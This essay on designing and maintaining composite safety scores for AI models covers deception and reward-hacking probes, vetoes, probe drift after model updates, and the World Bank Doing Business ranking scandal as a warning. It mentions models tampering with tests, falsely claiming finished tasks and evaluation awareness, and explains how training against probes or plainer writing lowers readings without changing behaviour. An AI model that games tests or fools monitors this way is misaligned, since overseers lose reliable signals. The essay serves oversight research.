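Anthropic publishes a summary number for visible behaviour. Its launch post for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has one chart of the overall level of misaligned behaviour and refers readers to the system card for more. The system card for version 5.1 lists the "misaligned behavior" score beside several dozen others.

Claude Mythos 5.1 does slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on that overall score. According to the card, it cooperates a little more with misuse and more readily accepts claims of permission that it can't verify. But it is less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints, invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished a task. A company that runs unattended coding agents for trusted staff might reasonably prefer it, while one that runs a public chatbot might not. Neither company could use the overall score to make that choice,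 because it doesn't show these differences.

Anthropic warns that the judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, even where that kind of misbehaviour is unlikely, so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models and are hard to interpret on their own. It also warns that many charts stop well short of the maximum score of 10, which makes small differences look large. The card lists seven blind spots of the test, including very long tasks, conversations in languages other than English and groups of agents working together.

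People make the final judgement about risk without a formula. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes Anthropic's assessment of severe risks this way: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thinks this usually produces good decisions, and he agrees that the model hasn't reached the next biological risk threshold. But he complains that readers don't know what result would have crossed it.

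### A display for models A and B

The top of this display shows the result most likely to change the decision. The display assumes 1,000 independent test transcripts per model, fixed limits of 0 and 1, and a veto on any reading above 0.80.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Veto** | **Triggered: reward hacking** | **None** |
| Worst signal | Reward hacking, 0.90 | All equal, 0.40 |
| Composite (equal-weight mean) | 0.35 | 0.40 |
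| 95% range from sampling | 0.33–0.37 | 0.38–0.42 |
| Range from mean to maximum | 0.35–0.90 | 0.40–0.40 |
| Deception probe | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Evaluation-awareness feature | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Attention-head score | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reward-hacking probe | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Transcripts to read | 20 highest on reward hacking, 20 random | 20 highest on each signal, 20 random |

A note below it should say that A looks riskier than B once reward hacking has more than 31.8% of the weight.

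Suppose the committee sees only a light that turns green when the mean is below 0.50. Both models get a green light. If the display also shows the two means, A looks better. Neither display would lead the committee to the reward-hacking transcripts.

The two ranges need separate labels. A reader who sees only the sampling ranges, which don't overlap, could conclude that A is certainly safer. The wider range for A means that the answer depends on how far low readings may offset a high one, not that A's true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.90.

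The links let the committee check what the 0.90 represents. If 18 of A's 20 highest-scoring transcripts show it tampering with tests, the committee has a strong reason to hold the release. If A is only discussing how tests work in those 18, the probe needs repair, and the display should mark A's score as unreliable until then. The display should also highlight the passage that raised each reading, with enough surrounding text to judge the context.

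Reading only the highest-scoring transcripts won't reveal misconduct that the probes miss, so the list also includes random ones. If people find no misconduct in 20 random transcripts, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. With 300, the upper limit is 1%. The display should show how many random transcripts people have read, because "no problems found" is hard to interpret without that number.

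Nobody has time to read such a table while an agent is working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people can't approve every action in a long chain and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A composite score could help choose those points. For example, an agent might need approval to delete a database if the score is 0.30 or higher, but to edit a draft only if it is 0.80 or higher. The consensus would relax such requirements for agents that have demonstrated reliability. That reliability has to be shown by a record of checked outcomes, not just a series of low scores.

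### What to publish with a score

Someone outside the company should be able to rebuild the score, or at least identify the choices it depends on. The table lists what that requires. The details on excluded signals and error rates are invented for this example.

| Item | For models A and B |
|---|---|
| Definition | Internal signs of deception and reward hacking in agent tasks, with two supporting signals; higher is worse; used for release decisions |
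| Signals excluded | Sabotage, because no probe passed the validity tests; two features with unreliable labels |
| Scaling | 0 is the average for honest transcripts and 1 the average for deliberate misconduct, from a named, fixed set |
| Weights | 0.25 each, chosen by judgement; the order of A and B reverses at 0.318 for reward hacking |
| Rule | Mean over transcripts, then arithmetic mean over signals, with a veto |
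| Thresholds | Hold above 0.50, or if any reading exceeds 0.80; both set before testing |
| Error rates | On single transcripts, the reward-hacking probe catches 210 of 300 labelled cases and flags 60 of 3,000 honest ones |
| Robustness | A is riskier under 31.9% of weightings with the mean, 57.9% with the root mean square and 100% with the maximum |

The list of excluded signals should include any that the developer tried and then dropped, with the reason and the date. Otherwise, a team could meet every other reporting requirement and still mislead readers by testing 30 signals and keeping only the four on which its model does well.

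Fixing the thresholds before testing answers Mowshowitz's complaint and makes any later change visible. A developer may have good reasons to raise a threshold after seeing the results, such as a faulty probe, but readers can judge those reasons only if they know the original threshold.

If a detector guards a public system, publishing its exact probe weights and alarm thresholds could help attackers design prompts that score just low enough to avoid an alarm. A developer could publish the score's definition, the method and the error rates, and give the weights and thresholds to an outside auditor. The argument for secrecy is weaker for an index that compares models, because the index doesn't block anything.

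Readers will skip much of this material. In a survey about the EU Code of Practice dashboard, fewer than half of respondents agreed that they understood what its score leaves out. The main exclusion and the veto therefore belong next to the score, with the rest a click away.

### The case for no composite

A detector that scores millions of transcripts needs a rule to turn its signals into an action, so only an index can do without a composite score. With four readings for each of two models, a committee can read all eight in a small table.

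Another argument against adding the signals together is that a composite score is either unnecessary or open to dispute. If one model has lower readings on every signal, the separate readings already show that it is safer by these measures. If each model is lower on some signals, as with A and B, the composite can rank them only by weighting the dangers against each other, and readers may reject those weights.

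The argument is strong for two models and weaker for 20. With 20, many pairs will have mixed results, but often one model will be slightly worse on one signal and much better on three, so nearly any reasonable weights will rank the pair the same way. A composite score sorts such a list quickly. It also shows a slow overall rise across many releases, which a reader could miss in a dozen separate lines that each move a little.

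Publishing only the components also lets developers quote results selectively. Suppose a new model is no safer than the old one, and a developer compares them on 40 independent measures. If each measure has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. The developer can then cite that measure in the announcement. A composite fixed in advance makes this harder, although the developer could still choose its formula to suit an expected result.

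A developer can also commit in advance to a limit for each signal instead of averaging them. This gives a clear decision, and nobody has to say how much reward hacking is as bad as a given amount of deception. These limits would hold back A and pass B. They wouldn't rank two models that both pass, but a release committee seldom needs that ranking, and a customer can compare the components that matter for the intended use. The developer still has to disclose as much about the limits as it would about a composite score, and use few enough signals to keep false alarms under control.

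For A and B, it is better to publish the components and the limits than a composite. A developer that still wants a composite on the front page should first be able to say how large an improvement on deception would make up for A's reward hacking, because averaging the components to get 0.35 already sets a trade-off between them.

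## Keeping the score reliable once it is in use

A developer that has set limits for models A and B will soon replace both models. Retraining changes a model's activations, and users find new uses for it. Either change can make the score misleading even if its formula stays the same, and the labels that could show whether the score still works arrive late.

### When the model changes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, updated the models in 12 ways and ran the unchanged probes again. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning, a round of further training, did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. Probes for private information had drops this large in 57% of tests and probes for refusals in 8%, so the parts of a composite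 can become unreliable at very different rates. Retraining the probes on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC, which suggests that the information was usually still there but the old probes no longer lined up with it.

AUROC can also stay the same while the alarm threshold fails. Suppose an update raises every score by one standard deviation of the harmless scores. The order of the transcripts doesn't change, so neither does AUROC. But if the harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that used to flag 1% of them now flags 9%.

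Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested frozen probes on 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. When Mistral 7B went from a base model to a chat model, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. When the chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. The false positive rate at least doubled or halved in eight of nine tests on updates that mostly turned base models into chat models, and in three of nine tests on other updates, such as new versions of chat models. Duan's criteria, which use AUROC, would have passed the probes in all 18 tests.

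To catch changes in the false positive rate, the builder runs a stored set of harmless transcripts through each new version and counts how many exceed the threshold. Across many layers, this check caught 94% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine tests where Shire and Kim tried it. However, resetting the threshold can't restore lost detection. For the Mistral chat model, detection was 40% before the update and 35% after the reset.

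Live traffic is a poor substitute for the stored set because nobody knows how much of it is harmful. Shire and Kim also tried moving the threshold to keep the share of flagged traffic the same after an update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5% in the meantime, the threshold rose too, and detection fell to between 21% and 32%.

### A fixed test set for every version

A useful test set includes stored transcripts and stored prompts. Running each version of the model on the same transcripts, word for word, shows whether the signals have changed, and having it answer the prompts afresh shows whether its behaviour has changed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a small version of this, in which the same 115 neutral prompts are rerun at every fine-tuning checkpoint.

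The fresh answers need their own labels. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between models from different families. Probes for properties of the prompt kept 94% to 99.5% of their above-chance AUROC. For sycophancy, where the label depends on whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user, AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for one kind of probe. This was partly because the models changed their answers on different prompts, so labels from one model were wrong for another.

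Stored transcripts also help keep an index on one scale. Suppose 0 is the average raw reading on honest transcripts and 1 the average on deceptive ones:

| | Honest set | Deceptive set | Model's own replies | Score with old limits | Score with limits measured again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| New version | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Most of the apparent doubling in deception under the old limits comes from the probe now giving higher readings on the same honest text. Measuring the limits again doesn't hide a real increase the way a moving reference does, because the transcripts stay the same. But it assumes that a model represents a lie it reads much as it represents its own, which the builder should check on new lies from each version.

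When the model changes, someone also has to reread the passages that activate each feature most strongly in the new version, because the feature's meaning may have changed. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the same feature dictionary to every checkpoint and defines a feature's drift as its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start. A positive drift can mean that the concept comes up more often, or that the feature now responds to something else. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, cites work in which features from a base model stayed relevant in the chat model but activated in different patterns.

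With the results of these checks, the builder can follow fixed rules for repairs:

1. If the false positive rate has moved but AUROC hasn't, reset the threshold.
2. If AUROC has fallen by 0.05 or more, or is below 0.70, retrain the probe on the new version's activations. These are the cut-offs that Duan fixed before the main experiment.
3. If the labelled texts no longer exist, fit a mapping from the new activations to the old ones on unlabelled text, and keep the old probe.
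4. After any repair, reset the threshold, test the signal on cases that played no part in the repair, and give it a new version number.

Mapping repaired all 111 stale probes that Duan tried it on, but the standard was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim found that mapping often left the false positive rate far from its target, so the last rule applies to every repair. Alpman and Altun recommend retraining whenever the labelled texts are available.

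### New inputs and late labels

A threshold can fail on new inputs even if the model stays the same. Tsatsos set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one collection but only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. Alpman and Altun set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from one source, but it flagged 27% of harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a Python process. Fitted head weights also lost their advantage on new datasets. Before relying on the alarm for a new use, the builder should measure the false positive rate on harmless examples of that use.

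A change in the mix of uses can also move an average. In the earlier example, harmless chats averaged 0.20 and harmless agent transcripts 0.36. If chats grow from half of the traffic to 90%, the overall average falls from 0.28 to 0.22, although the average for each kind stays the same. An index should therefore give each kind of transcript a fixed weight. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, add that averages in production mostly reflect frequent, easy tasks and can hide rare, severe failures, so scores for the hardest kind of task should be reported separately.

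Some failures can't be detected without labels. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for labels a "blind period". In simulations with about 590,000 card payments, monitoring without labels detected every change that altered the inputs, but missed changes that affected only which payments were fraudulent. The equivalent for a safety score is a new way of cheating that none of the probes respond to.

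If reviewers take 60 days to confirm misconduct and a new version of the model comes out every 45 days, every label describes a version that is no longer in use. The developer can shorten the wait by sending a small random sample of current transcripts to fast review each week. The developer should also show the date of the newest labelled case next to the score.

### Replacing a signal

Sooner or later, a better probe will replace an old one. In this invented series, the new probe gives lower readings than the old one on the same releases:

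| Release | Old probe | New probe | Silent splice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | – | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 5 | – | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The old and new probes both show deception rising with every release. But a developer who switches probes at release 4 without saying so appears to have cut deception by almost a third. The developer can prevent this by running both probes on releases 3 and 4 and publishing both sets of readings. The new reading is 0.6 times the old one in both releases, so the old probe would probably have given about 0.40 at release 5. With only one shared release, the developer couldn't have checked whether that ratio was stable. A developer that still has the weights for releases 1 and 2 can do better by fitting the new probe to those releases too.

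Doing Business, the World Bank's yearly ranking of 190 economies by how easy their rules make it to run a company, shows how much an unmarked change of method can matter. India's rank jumped from 130th to 100th in one year. Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, told BloombergQuint that it would have moved from about 119th to 114th without the newly added indicators. Sandefur and Wadhwa rebuilt Chile's ranks from 2006 to 2018 using a single method and set of countries, and attributed the swings in its official rank to changes in method rather than in law. Romer's *Doing Business* used a set of variables fixed in advance and likewise found a smaller change for Chile.

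Shanta Devarajan, a senior director at the Bank, answered on the World Bank blog that changes in method are not a valid criticism, and that India had earned its rise with eight reforms in a year. Sandefur, writing for the Center for Global Development, agreed that the changes were meant as improvements and that India had reformed. Neither point justifies comparing ranks from two different methods. The Bank could have adopted the better method and also published a second series using the old one.

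### Choosing the formula after seeing the result

A more serious problem ended Doing Business. In October 2017, its team had finished the 2018 edition with China in 85th place, down from 78th. The Bank was then negotiating a capital increase, and China was one of its important members. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a law firm's report to the Bank's board, describes what happened next.

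Aides to the Bank's president had the team calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which came to 70th. The chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. The next idea was to count only the better-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have raised other countries too. Finally, a small group looked for data points open to "reasonable question" and changed three of them, which put China 78th, the same rank as the year before.

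The inquiry also covers three countries in the 2020 edition. Taipei Times (2020) reported the Bank's corrections:

| Country | Edition | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2018 | 78th | 85th |
| Saudi Arabia | 2020 | Most improved | Not most improved |
| United Arab Emirates | 2020 | 16th | 16th, with a slightly lower score |
| Azerbaijan | 2020 | Outside the ten most improved | Among the ten most improved |

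*World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* (Niepelt) quotes a statement in which Georgieva disagrees "fundamentally" with the inquiry's findings about her role. The investigators said that Simeon Djankov, a founder of the index, directed changes in both editions. He denied any part in revising the 2018 edition and defended his decisions on Azerbaijan. The investigators found no proof that the president, Jim Yong Kim, directly ordered improper changes. They relied on the Bank's own reviews for the accuracy of the data.

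Some of the changes were defensible individually. For instance, experts did disagree about a Chinese law on secured loans. But the team was wrong to look for such disagreements only where they would raise China's rank.

A safety team can do the same without changing any data. Suppose a release must score 0.50 or lower to pass, and its scores under different defensible formulas average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the scores follow a bell curve, a formula fixed in advance has a 25% chance of passing the release. A team that tries five unrelated formulas has a 77% chance of finding at least one that passes it.

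### Improving the number without the behaviour

The Bank also sold advice to countries it ranked, including projects aimed at improving their Doing Business results. Machen and colleagues warn that this could look like paying for a better rank. Even honest advice like this steers effort towards whatever the index measures.

A developer under pressure to lower a score has similar options. If the probes respond to dramatic writing, as with models E and F, training a model to write plainly lowers every reading without changing its behaviour. Research on training a model against its own probes, including *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), has found that a fixed probe can stop detecting the behaviour it targets, although refitted probes in that study could still detect it.

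### Safeguards

The formula should have a date and a version number before anyone sees the results, and any change should take effect only from the next release. Doing Business staff told the investigators that they followed this practice, but none could produce a written rule. That made it easier for a manager to introduce a new method weeks before publication, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

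The person who owns the score shouldn't report to the team it rates or to anyone who wants the model released. Staff on the World Bank's Doing Business report said they couldn't refuse instructions from World Bank leaders without risking their jobs. Machen and colleagues recommend keeping rankings inside the team until they are final, having outsiders audit the data regularly, and protecting staff who object. A developer could withhold the score from the product team until the owner has approved it, and let the owner take objections directly to the board.

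Some signals should stay out of the composite so that they can be used to check it. Suppose the composite's deception reading falls from 0.40 to 0.25 over two releases, while a separate deception probe, trained on different data, falls only from 0.41 to 0.40. The developer has probably lowered the reading more than it has reduced the model's deception. The probe works as a check only while nobody uses it to train or select models, so the owner should replace it from time to time.

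People will sometimes have good reasons to override a score. The record of each override should include the original result, the decision, who made it and why, and, later, the outcome. If the developer overrides ten "hold" results in a year and no "release" results, the limit does little to prevent releases.

### When to withdraw the score

World Bank staff reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, almost three years after the edition that misranked China. The Bank paused the index and published corrections that December, when it still planned another edition (World Bank, 2020). Nine months later, it announced that it was ending the index (World Bank, 2021).

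A developer can avoid deciding this under pressure by writing the conditions down beforehand. Boston and colleagues grade failures by severity, from those that can wait to those that stop all automated processing. A safety score could use a similar scheme:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The newest labels predate the current version | Mark the score as unconfirmed |
| The false positive rate on stored transcripts doubles or halves | Suspend the alarm until the owner has reset and tested it |
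| A signal's AUROC falls below 0.70 | Withdraw that signal and every composite that uses it |
| The composite improves for two releases and the separate signals don't | Stop publishing the trend until someone explains the gap |
| Serious misconduct occurs in a model that the score passed | Suspend the score's use in release decisions |
| Someone changed data or the formula after seeing the result, without recording it | Withdraw the affected results and publish corrected ones |

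The limits are judgements, and a developer whose failures are rarer or more serious might choose stricter ones. The plan must also state what happens while there is no score. If releases go ahead by default, a team that expects a bad result gains from a broken probe. The default should therefore be stricter than the score's usual requirements. For example, it could block releases until people have reviewed a fixed number of transcripts.
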